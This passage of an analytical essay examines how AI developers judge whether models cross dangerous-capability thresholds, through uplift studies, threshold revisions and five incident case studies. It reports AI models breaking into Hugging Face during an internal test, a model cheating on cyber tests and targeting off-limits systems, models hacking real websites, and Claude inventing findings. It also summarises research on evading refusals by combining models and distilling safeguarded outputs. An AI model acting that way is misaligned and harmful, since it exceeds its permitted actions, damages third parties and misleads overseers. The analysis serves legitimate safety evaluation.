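Experts can also misjudge how much a model helps novices. They may rate its advice as useless because they already know it, even though a beginner would not. They also sometimes overestimate its help, because they correct its mistakes as they go. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's system card for the earlier Mythos 5 describes chemistry tests in which the model stated figures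 with equal confidence whether it had found them or made them up, and testers could tell the difference only by working the figures out again. A plan that an expert produced with Mythos 5 therefore shows little about what a novice would have produced.

### What the uplift studies cover

Most of the controlled studies in biology are about novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet for laboratory tasks that stood in for parts of a virology project. In the model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models multiplied success on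 a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their success.

Novices gained far more on problems they could solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with models were about four times as accurate. Experts with only the internet had attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that a more skilful user could have got better results from them.

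A plausible explanation for the difference is that models supplied knowledge more easily than manual skill, although the tasks differed in other ways. If so, people who already have the manual skill but lack the knowledge, like the technicians in Story C, would gain the most, and neither study tested such people.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, mentions a gain of 1.42 times from a study of 2025 models that Anthropic cites. Mowshowitz isn't very worried by a gain of that size, since he expects AI to speed up nearly all mental work. He would worry about a tenfold gain, and more about people doing things they previously couldn't do at all. But an average can hide such people, because it will look modest if nine users in ten gain nothing and the tenth gets past the obstacle that had always stopped them.

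Evidence on skilled attackers comes from much smaller exercises. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had seven chemists with doctorates work with the model and three work with only the internet. It reports significant uplift for the chemists who used the model, but with only three in the other group, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the comparison. In another exercise, five teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams rated the model's help as moderate to high at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. All five teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how they would have done without it.

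In a third exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence for rice against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Sixteen hours is two working days, so by that estimate the teams worked about 36 times faster, well beyond the tenfold gain that would worry Mowshowitz. However, the estimate is the graders' opinion, and no team did the task without a model for comparison.

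Anthropic concluded that access to Mythos 5 had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge, but six teams are too few to establish that. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five. They could also take them, less often, if specialists still had a real advantage. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead. Graders still could not reliably tell whose work was whose, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was that they noticed technical problems the model had not flagged.

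These exercises, all on paper, can inform a threat model in which educated people have expert help with the AI. An independent assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, argues that the determination rests mostly on human tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. Two of those three rated Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. With so few experts, one more of either opinion could have changed the summary considerably.

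*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports one of the few controlled studies in cybersecurity, though it is already old. Meta gave 62 volunteers from its own staff two hacking challenges, the first with only the internet and the second with the Llama 3 405B model as well. Half of them had experience in offensive security, and neither half improved significantly on the second challenge. Everyone used the model second, so practice, tiredness or a difference in difficulty may have affected the result.

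The study is weak evidence about attackers today, because the best models can now break into a simulated company network on their own. A novice who can start and pay for such a model has roughly the ability it shows when working alone. Testing a model alone therefore gives a reasonable idea of how much it helps novices, but doesn't measure what a skilled intruder gains by steering it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) judges uplift in real cases by speed, scale and depth. A professional crew could gain speed and scale without attempting anything it couldn't do before, and a test that records only whether an attack succeeds would miss both gains.

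### Several models, tools and people

Testers usually examine one model at a time, but attackers can use several. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weak model that complied but lacked ability. In one method, a person split a harmful task into parts, giving the difficult but harmless parts to the strong model and the easy but harmful ones to the weak model. In the other, the weak model wrote harmless questions for the strong model and used the answers to complete the task. The pairs produced results such as insecure code and manipulative tweets much more often than either model did alone.

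The strong models in the paper had the ability but refused to use it, so the combination defeated a safeguard. A failure story based on this result counts against the determination only if the combination can do something that the tested model could not do even without refusals.

Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026) took the idea further in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They asked frontier models with safeguards harmless questions in subjects close to a dangerous one, then trained open-weight models on the answers. In tests on hazardous chemistry, this closed about 40% of the gap between the original open model and a frontier model without safeguards. A finding that the open model is below a threshold could therefore turn out to be wrong even if its developer measured it correctly on the day of release and trained it as an attacker would, because the developer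 would not have had the answers of a stronger model that came out later.

Combining tools can also raise ability directly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test built with the company Dyno Therapeutics. Models had to predict which altered versions of a virus shell with uses in medicine would still package properly. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

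| Resources | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0.798 | 0.837 |
| With a ready-made AI model of protein sequences | 0.831 | 0.844 |
| With public data on a related virus, to train its own | 0.783 | 0.827 |

With the specialised model, Opus 4.8 almost matched Mythos Preview working alone. The gains are small, and each figure comes from only eight attempts. But Anthropic used Mythos Preview as an upper limit when it assessed Opus 4.8, and the test shows that a cheap extra tool can close much of the gap between a model and its upper limit. Developers can guard against this by giving both models the tools an attacker could download.

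An attacker may also divide a project into parts that look harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. This is mainly a problem for safeguards, but it matters for a determination when the person who divides the work also makes up for a weakness the developer was relying on. For example, Mythos 5 tended to lose track of requirements over long sessions. A project manager who keeps a written list of the requirements largely removes that weakness, though not the model's difficulty in coming up with original ideas.

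For each weakness listed in the determination, the organiser can have challengers ask whether a person, a program or another model could make up for it, and whether the attacker in the threat model would have access to that help. A weakness that an expert could make up for is reassuring about novices but much less so about expert teams.

A threshold defined for a single attacker can also be wrong when there are many attackers. In the invented table, the novice's chance of success stays tiny even with the model. But if 10,000 such novices tried, the model would raise the expected number of successes from 0.1 to about three. Nobody expects 10,000 people to attempt a biological weapon, but many people already attempt cybercrime, and each of them can use a model against thousands of targets.

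### Changes after the determination

A determination applies to a model combined with the software, prices and public knowledge of a particular month. Afterwards, software can improve, prices can fall and public knowledge can grow. If the model's weights are open, the model can change too.

Better software is the most predictable change. Anthropic expected that better prompting and software around the model could probably reduce two of Mythos 5's weaknesses: inventing citations and data, and losing track of requirements. A determination that treats these weaknesses as reassuring will become less reliable as that software appears. It would be safer to base the determination on weaknesses that have persisted through several generations of tools, or to test the model with a prototype of the expected improvements.

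Knowledge of earlier attempts can also help a model. In another test with Dyno, models had to design genetic sequences after seeing a small set of measurements. Anthropic then gave them eight reports of earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, along with more time and twice as many tokens. Both Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview generally did better without being retrained. Anthropic added the reports and increased the budget together, so the test can't show which mattered more. Still, people make similar information available whenever they publish detailed accounts of what worked and what didn't.

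However, more data doesn't always help. In the virus-shell test, both models did slightly worse when they had public data and instructions to train their own predictor. A challenger who blames "new public data" should therefore specify which data.

The effect of cheaper computing is easier to estimate. Suppose the attacker in a threat model has $1,000 to spend on computing, and prices fall tenfold in the year after the developer's tests. The attacker can then afford a run that would have cost $10,000 at the time of the tests. A developer that wants its finding to hold for that year can test with a budget of $10,000 in the first place.

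How much these changes matter depends on who controls the model. The developer of a closed model can test it again with new tools and restrict or withdraw it if the result is worrying. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced risk reports every three to six months that cover all the company's publicly deployed models, including old ones. A developer that has released open weights can repeat the tests but can't recall the copies. Its finding that the model is below the threshold has to remain true for as long as anyone wants to use the model, whatever they may add to it. That is a much stronger claim than saying the model was below the threshold on the day of release.

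### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Sometimes a developer is right about the attacker and the route but sets the threshold in the wrong place. Anthropic, for example, has published several versions of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons. By February 2026, the threshold covered help to threat actors more generally. The version of 26 May 2026 changed the criterion from help to substitution.

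| | February to May 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Example of a user | A moderately resourced team with expert backing | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Part of the work | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Everything from design to deployment |
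| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Suggested baseline | None | The best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic's May update revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The system card for Opus 4.8 says the change clarifies what the company had always intended. It adds that Anthropic's past arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one.

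Critics dispute the word "clarification". The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* calls the change a revision that raises the bar. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and the change a weakening of the policy. Both are right that the new threshold requires a more demanding kind of help, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing anyone. But the new threshold isn't strictly harder to cross, because it covers weapons on the scale of COVID-19, while the old one covered only far worse weapons. A model that could replace the scarce specialists for a weapon on that scale, but no worse, would cross only the new threshold.

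Anthropic's argument also applies only to past models. Even if every model below the old threshold is also below the new one, a later model could be above the old threshold and below the new one. The finding that it doesn't cross the new threshold would be true, but Anthropic would no longer have a threshold that covered the help the model could give an attacker.

Mythos 5, which Anthropic assessed after the change, may be such a model. Anthropic determined that it did not cross the new threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought Mythos 5 could not replace most world-class experts, except perhaps in a few areas, because the model was too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. But it also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially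 increase their chances of success". It is hard to see how a model could do that without significantly helping them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August risk report explicitly states both that Anthropic's models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift and that they do not meet the new threshold.

Anthropic's own estimates show why help short of substitution matters. As Mowshowitz reports them, the August report puts the chance that a given threat actor attempts such a weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or not, at 5–20% per decade. Ten actors and the highest figures give

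10 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02,

or one in 50 per decade, which matches the high-end estimate that Mowshowitz quotes. If a model tripled the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 10% to 30%, the result would triple to 6%. The model could do this by saving time and catching mistakes, and the team might still need its world-leading specialist. Mowshowitz considers several of these inputs too low, but the proportional effect of the model's help would be the same with higher ones.

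### Is a narrow threshold better?

The narrow wording, substitution for specialists, has advantages. "Significant help" has no obvious lower limit, because a literature search that saves a team a month is already help. If every strong model crosses a threshold, a developer can't use it to identify which new model needs more protection. Substitution suggests a definite experiment in which generalists with the model compete against specialists and either side could win.

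It may also identify the right obstacle. If well-funded teams fail mainly because they can't recruit one of a few hundred people, a model that speeds up everything else doesn't solve their problem. Mowshowitz is more open to the idea that a developer can list the bottlenecks for making weapons than those for an AI going wrong by itself, and he calls a model replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario.

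He objects to using it as the only one. He argues that a team faces many barriers, which together protect the world even if no single one is decisive, and that a model could lower several without removing any. In the invented table, for example, the expert team's chance of success rises by 18 percentage points although the model makes only a small difference at each step. He also suspects that a well-funded state programme would have a chance with only second-tier virologists. If so, the lack of a world-leading one was never the bottleneck. Finally, he doesn't see why a model should have to support the whole project when a team might need help with only one part of it.

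Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 also casts some doubt on how testable the narrow threshold is. The rice exercise came closest to testing substitution, and Anthropic called it the strongest sign from any single evaluation that the model might be near the threshold. Yet Anthropic determined that the model was below it, based on experts' observations about ideas and error recovery. That may well have been correct, since planning how to protect a crop falls far short of developing a weapon. But Anthropic still had to make a judgement call that a sharper threshold might have avoided.

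The finding that Mythos 5 was below the threshold made less difference to restrictions on use than to security against theft. Anthropic restricted access to frontier biology in Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, even though the model was below the threshold. Its policy calls for much the same above the threshold, with protections at least as strong as the existing ones over a wider range of uses. For models above the threshold, the policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt security strict enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level alone. It acknowledges that a determined state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. A failure story that blames the threshold would be most useful if it described this route and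 explained whether a different finding would have led to better security.

Mowshowitz expects companies in general to behave this way. He thinks they will treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it is technically below, and will move the threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly. He considers the first sensible but still objects to the pattern, because thresholds were originally meant to settle a company's response before it had a product waiting for release.

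A challenger who blames the threshold can make the complaint testable by writing a replacement. For example, the new threshold might cover any model that at least doubles the chance that a funded team of recent PhDs completes a difficult but harmless project within a year. The developer can then ask whether it could run that test and which of its existing models would cross the new threshold. If they all would, including models that nobody considers dangerous, the new threshold is too broad. If only the newest would, the developer has learned something it could not have learned from the narrow threshold. It can keep the narrow threshold and report the broader result beside it, so that readers are less likely to take "below the threshold" to mean "little help".

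## What went wrong when real determinations were challenged or followed by harm?

In the five cases below, no later event clearly showed that a model exceeded a threshold its developer had said it was below. But attacks happened, reviewers found the evidence thin, and one developer gave a different answer nine months later. Most of the problems were not with the test scores. In one case the most dangerous model had no published rating, and in another the developer had set no threshold for the kind of harm that occurred.

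### GPT-5.6 Sol and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published its rating of Sol on 9 July 2026. Its main evidence against a Critical rating was VulnLMP, an internal test in which Sol spent days at a time looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software and trying to turn them into working attacks. Sol got further than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI concluded that Sol searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work.

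Outside testers' results were consistent with this. Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges on real software and hardware, and it solved 19, none from the hardest group. AISI tested Sol on The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a small company network. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI judged that Sol could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone gave it access and told it to.

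Sol's score on Irregular's hard challenges later rose from about 5% in the system card to 17% in Irregular's comparison with Astra. A challenger would want to know why. The difference may mean little if Irregular changed the set of challenges in between, but if it gave Sol better tools or a larger budget, the July tests understated what Sol could do.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test but had not intended them to attack anyone. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the main part of the attack from 8 July and its peak from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI had published the determination just as the attack was getting under way, without knowing about it, and found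 evidence of its own role only on 20 July.

Several outsiders argued that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models …*, quotes three of them in *Fortune*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode AI, thought it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold gave the same answer. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

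The dispute depends on how a few words in the definition of Critical are interpreted. A model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI came close to that wording when it concluded in its announcement that advanced models can find and exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems", but it did not settle whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target. The other way to reach Critical requires working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many critical systems. Johnson acknowledged that the flaws in this incident might not have been severe enough.

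OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical. On 28 July it promised to take its findings to its safety committees under the Preparedness Framework, and on 7 August it repeated that Sol was High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes many new security controls but gives no rating for the unreleased model. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September, it said Astra was the first model to get that rating, so it had evidently not rated the unreleased model Critical.

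By then OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model, which it described as a research prototype it had never meant to release. A Critical rating would no longer have changed how the company handled the model. But outsiders would have learned from a rating whether OpenAI had developed a Critical model without the safeguards its framework requires during development.

The case does not plainly refute the rating of Sol, because the prototype led the attack. OpenAI could find out what Sol could have done without the prototype by repeating the test with Sol alone in a sealed environment. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, have studied about 1,300 transcripts from the agents involved, which might also show how much Sol contributed. If Sol could have carried out the attack alone, the tests behind the rating missed something. Cooperation between agents is a better candidate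 explanation than a small computing budget, because about 700 agents took part in the attack and VulnLMP already used a large budget.

AISI's results from December give the rating some support. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Sol failed every attempt to break into a well-defended network that both Astra models broke into. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Their success shows that the test was possible, so Sol's failure is good evidence that it was weaker at this kind of attack. But Zero Energy is relevant mainly to one of the two ways to reach Critical, and the result came almost five months too late to justify the original rating.

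The incident also fits a failure story in which the threat model assumed the wrong attacker. A misuse threat model starts with a malicious person, but here the models did the damage themselves while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI had reported in the system card that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports an AISI finding, published on the day of OpenAI's announcement, that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of its cybersecurity test runs.

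OpenAI later built a simulation from the hardest tasks in the original test. Without its production safeguards, Sol, which was rated High, targeted off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did, despite its higher rating of Critical. The ratings describe what a model can do, so they don't indicate what it will do unprompted.

OpenAI had also used an inability argument in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Critics argued that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the rating required. OpenAI replied that these applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that Codex had not been shown to have that ability. After the break-in, Johnson pointed out that the models involved clearly did have it, and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI may well have been right about Codex,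 but a company that uses a model's weakness to justify leaving out a safeguard has to check that every successor still has that weakness.

### An espionage campaign with no threshold to cross

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had breached a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated some findings and invented others, so the attackers had to check its results. Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as automated as Anthropic believed, partly because the company had published little technical evidence.

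Anthropic had made no below-threshold determination for cybersecurity that the campaign could prove wrong, because its policy at the time set no formal threshold in that area. Anthropic tested its models on hacking challenges and published the results in its system cards, but had not stated a level of ability at which stronger safeguards would be necessary.

Having a threshold might not have changed much for Anthropic, though a challenger might conclude that it should have had one. OpenAI had a formal threshold and did not rate any model High for cybersecurity until February 2026, about five months after Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. The comparison is rough because the two companies' models differed, but a similar threshold at Anthropic could easily have led to a finding that its model was below the threshold, and to the same safeguards.

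The failure story that fits best is about scope. The attackers were skilled, probably gained speed and scale from the model, and made the important decisions themselves. A threshold for models that can carry out a whole attack without human help would not cover such a campaign, however much work the model did. The harm was also far below the scale that most thresholds concern, including OpenAI's. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards too, so a pre-mortem would refer that part of the story to the people who maintain them.

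Anthropic responded by banning the accounts, notifying the affected organisations and improving its detection of such attacks. Mowshowitz found it odd that "even now" cybersecurity was not among the main threat models in the company's August 2026 risk report. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice.

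### A small panel of experts for Mythos 5.1

No known harm has followed Anthropic's determination that Claude Mythos 5.1 is below its novel-weapons threshold. Outsiders who examined the public evidence agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was too weak for future models.

Anthropic relied mainly on people who worked with the model or graded its output. They found that it lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas, and that it was too often overconfident. MCNAIR's review objected to how few experts took part but accepted that the model was unlikely to cross the threshold.

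MCNAIR also suspected that one of the automated tests had not brought out the model's full ability. In this test, people and models tackled the same sequence-design task. The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. MCNAIR priced the tokens at $50, put a suitable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had received 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Pay and tokens alone give a wider gap:

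2 × $150 ÷ $50 = 6, and 3 × $250 ÷ $50 = 15.

Including the cost of the model's other computing would narrow the gap, but the size of the gap matters less than whether the model's score was still rising at one million tokens. MCNAIR asked Anthropic to publish scores at larger budgets or explain why one million tokens was enough.

Its other main criticism was that no outside body appeared to have checked the determination before release. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess some other dangers, such as the model acting autonomously, but disclosed no equivalent check for biology and chemistry. OpenAI did arrange for SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, to test versions of Sol before release, including one without the usual guardrails. According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded that the model could substantially help some people,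 including laboratory experts with little computing experience. A small panel recruited by the developer might not include anyone with that background.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to MCNAIR, but it has tried other kinds of review. For the August risk report, it gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. The Next Web reports that the model's review took 24 minutes and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticism fair and said a fuller response would have been worthwhile with more time, but published the report anyway. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have demanded an outside review of the report but did not.

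If serious misuse of Mythos 5.1 came to light, challengers could reuse two of the stories about Larkfield's fictional L4. In one, the testers gave the model too little computing power, and in the other they asked too few people. Both explanations remain possible for Mythos 5.1, but neither is evidence that the determination is wrong.

### A staff survey about automated research

The next case involves a threshold for automating AI research rather than for misuse. Such automation could make AI progress too fast for safety work to keep up. The case belongs here because Anthropic's answer changed so quickly.

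In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold. Most of the automated tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

METR reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it was small, had coarse answer options and framed its questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had already seen people misjudge AI's effect on their work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had cut their working time by about 20%, when the tools had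 increased it by 19%.

A larger survey would fix only part of this problem. Even 160 respondents would all have worked at Anthropic with the same tools, and they might all have made the same mistake.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could replace researchers altogether, and that this could also be dangerous.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but by the time of the review it also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating a key field of research. Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response, and METR covered them in an updated review.

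On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The filing does not show that the February determination was wrong, because the statement was not about Opus 4.6 and Anthropic had reworded the threshold since February. The newer threshold covers a speed-up in research that the company either observes or expects, which is closer to the danger METR had raised than a question about replacing junior staff.

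The reversal shows how quickly a determination can become out of date, even if it was right. The staff were asked about the next three months, so their answers, however accurate, could not support any claim about November. By August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and its clearest tests no longer registered improvements in its models. A challenger in February could have asked when the finding would expire, and how Anthropic would notice a large speed-up if its tests had stopped measuring one.

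### Contractor traffic without biology filters

Anthropic's August report also disclosed a safeguard failure unrelated to capability tests. In May 2025 the company began releasing models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. For the next eleven months, those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talked with the models and rated their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off logging, so the conversations never reached Anthropic's usual reviewers.

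Anthropic later used one of its models to search everything people had typed during this period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring, within limits. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming conversations had been real misuse disguised as an exercise, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in 20. A bigger uncertainty is whether the search overlooked harmful conversations among the other 133 million exchanges.

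Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also concluded that it was more likely than it had thought to have similar problems it didn't know about. Its February report had not considered the contractor platforms. Anthropic therefore raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

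None of this makes a capability finding wrong. Anthropic had installed the filters because it already treated the models as able to give dangerous help, and the filters then failed to cover some of the models' users. A pre-mortem on a determination should leave this case out, and the Larkfield example excludes such cases by stipulating that no safeguard broke. A developer that wants to find such gaps needs a separate exercise on its safeguards.

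The gap does show how much can depend on a determination when a safeguard fails. In a related incident, a few contractors obtained unauthorized access, which for about two weeks included Mythos Preview without its biology filters. During that time, protection against the model helping someone develop a novel weapon depended much more on the limits of its own ability. If Anthropic had been wrong about those limits, the filters would not have been there to make up for the error.

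### The stories that recur

| Case | Did later events show a capability finding to be false? | Best-fitting failure story | Warning on record beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No. A stronger model led the attack. | The rating did not cover the prototype, and misuse threat models leave out a model acting unprompted. | Sol exceeded users' wishes more often than GPT-5.5 did. |
| Espionage using Claude | There was no below-threshold determination to test. | The policy had no threshold for this harm. | The lack of a threshold was public. |
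| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No harm is known. | The tests used too few experts and perhaps too little computing. | MCNAIR raised both points. |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No. The later answer concerned other models and a reworded threshold. | The finding went out of date. | METR warned about a speed-up short of full automation. |
| Contractor filters | No. | A safeguard did not cover everyone. | Anthropic noticed none. |

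Two of the cases began inside the developer's own operations. OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test, and Anthropic's filters failed to cover people working on its behalf. Both companies had concentrated their protections elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that before the incident it did not monitor every training and test run in which models used tools. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own tests. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company did not notice until OpenAI's incident prompted it to look back. If the organiser of a pre-mortem stipulates that "attackers used the released model", this will steer challengers away from failures inside the developer's own operations.

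Thresholds have also repeatedly described a different danger from the one that appeared. OpenAI's levels for cybersecurity leave out a model's tendency to attack without being asked. Anthropic had no level for cyber espionage, and its February question about replacing researchers did not capture a general speed-up. Better tests of the same abilities would not have fixed any of these gaps.

The outside reviews of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 4.6 also both accepted the developer's conclusion while criticising the evidence behind it. Weak support for a finding does not make it false, and METR relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report to reach the same conclusion. But a developer whose conclusion is accepted may be tempted to ignore the criticism and use the same weak methods on a stronger model.

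The list includes no case of the simplest failure, in which the model was above the threshold all along. Developers may have been right about their models so far, or such errors may rarely come to light because few people attempt mass harm and developers replace their models within months. Five cases are too few to tell which explanation is right, especially since they all come from two companies. According to The Next Web, no competitor has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguard failures, so we can't conclude that developers missing from the list made fewer mistakes.

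### Why the cases look easier to foresee than they were

Someone who knows how a case ended will find it hard to read the earlier documents as people read them at the time, an effect called hindsight bias. Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975, and Chen and colleagues successfully replicated one of the experiments in 2021.

In the system card for Sol, OpenAI remarked that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' wishes more often than its predecessor. In hindsight, this looks like a forecast of the break-in. But OpenAI also reported that Sol scored worse than GPT-5.5 on a test of gory content (0.708 compared with 0.800), and forecast a 40% relative rise in prohibited sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07%. These were warnings too, but they have played no part in the later argument. A reader on 9 July could not easily have known which warning would matter.

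The same applies to the early signals OpenAI overlooked during the incident. The company wrote in August that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of them could have triggered an earlier response. To judge whether staff should have acted on them, an outsider would need to know how many similar signals had turned out to be harmless. Investigators collect the signals that preceded the attack but have little reason to count the harmless ones.

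A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose developers make 200 determinations and 10 are wrong. A warning, such as an unexplained test result, appears in the file for 8 of the 10 wrong determinations and 57 of the 190 right ones.

| | Warning in the file | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong determinations | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Right determinations | 57 | 133 | 190 |
| Total | 65 | 135 | 200 |

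A developer who saw a warning in a file would have faced only an 8 in 65 chance, or about 12%, that the determination was wrong. That is well above the overall rate of 5% and might justify another test, but accepting the determination would have been far from an obvious mistake. Someone who studies only the failures may conclude that the developers were careless, because 80% of those files contain a warning.

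Hindsight can also make a determination look better than it was. Sol's failure on Zero Energy makes the July rating look better founded than it was, because OpenAI could not have known the result. METR identified a gap in the argument when it remarked on a speed-up short of full automation, but it did not predict what would happen nine months later. Anthropic's November statement makes the remark look like a prediction, yet METR judged in the same review that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low.

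Statements of what people expected, made before or just after an event, help to correct for this. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range. After the Astra models defeated it, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The result surprised the people who had designed the test, though it may now seem inevitable because OpenAI had declared Astra Critical three months earlier.

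A fairer way to judge one of these determinations is to read only what was available when the developer made it, estimate how likely it is to be wrong before looking at anything later, and then do the same for several determinations that nobody has disputed. If thin surveys, small panels and odd test results are just as common in the undisputed cases, they are less useful for predicting which determinations will fail than the five cases suggest.

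## How should a failure story change the determination?

Larkfield's eight challengers explained what would probably be the cause of a disaster involving L4, if one happened. But Larkfield needs to know how likely L4 is to be above the threshold, and what to do until it finds out. A story can therefore be an excellent answer to the organiser's question and still give Larkfield little reason to change its determination.

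### Likely causes and likely harm

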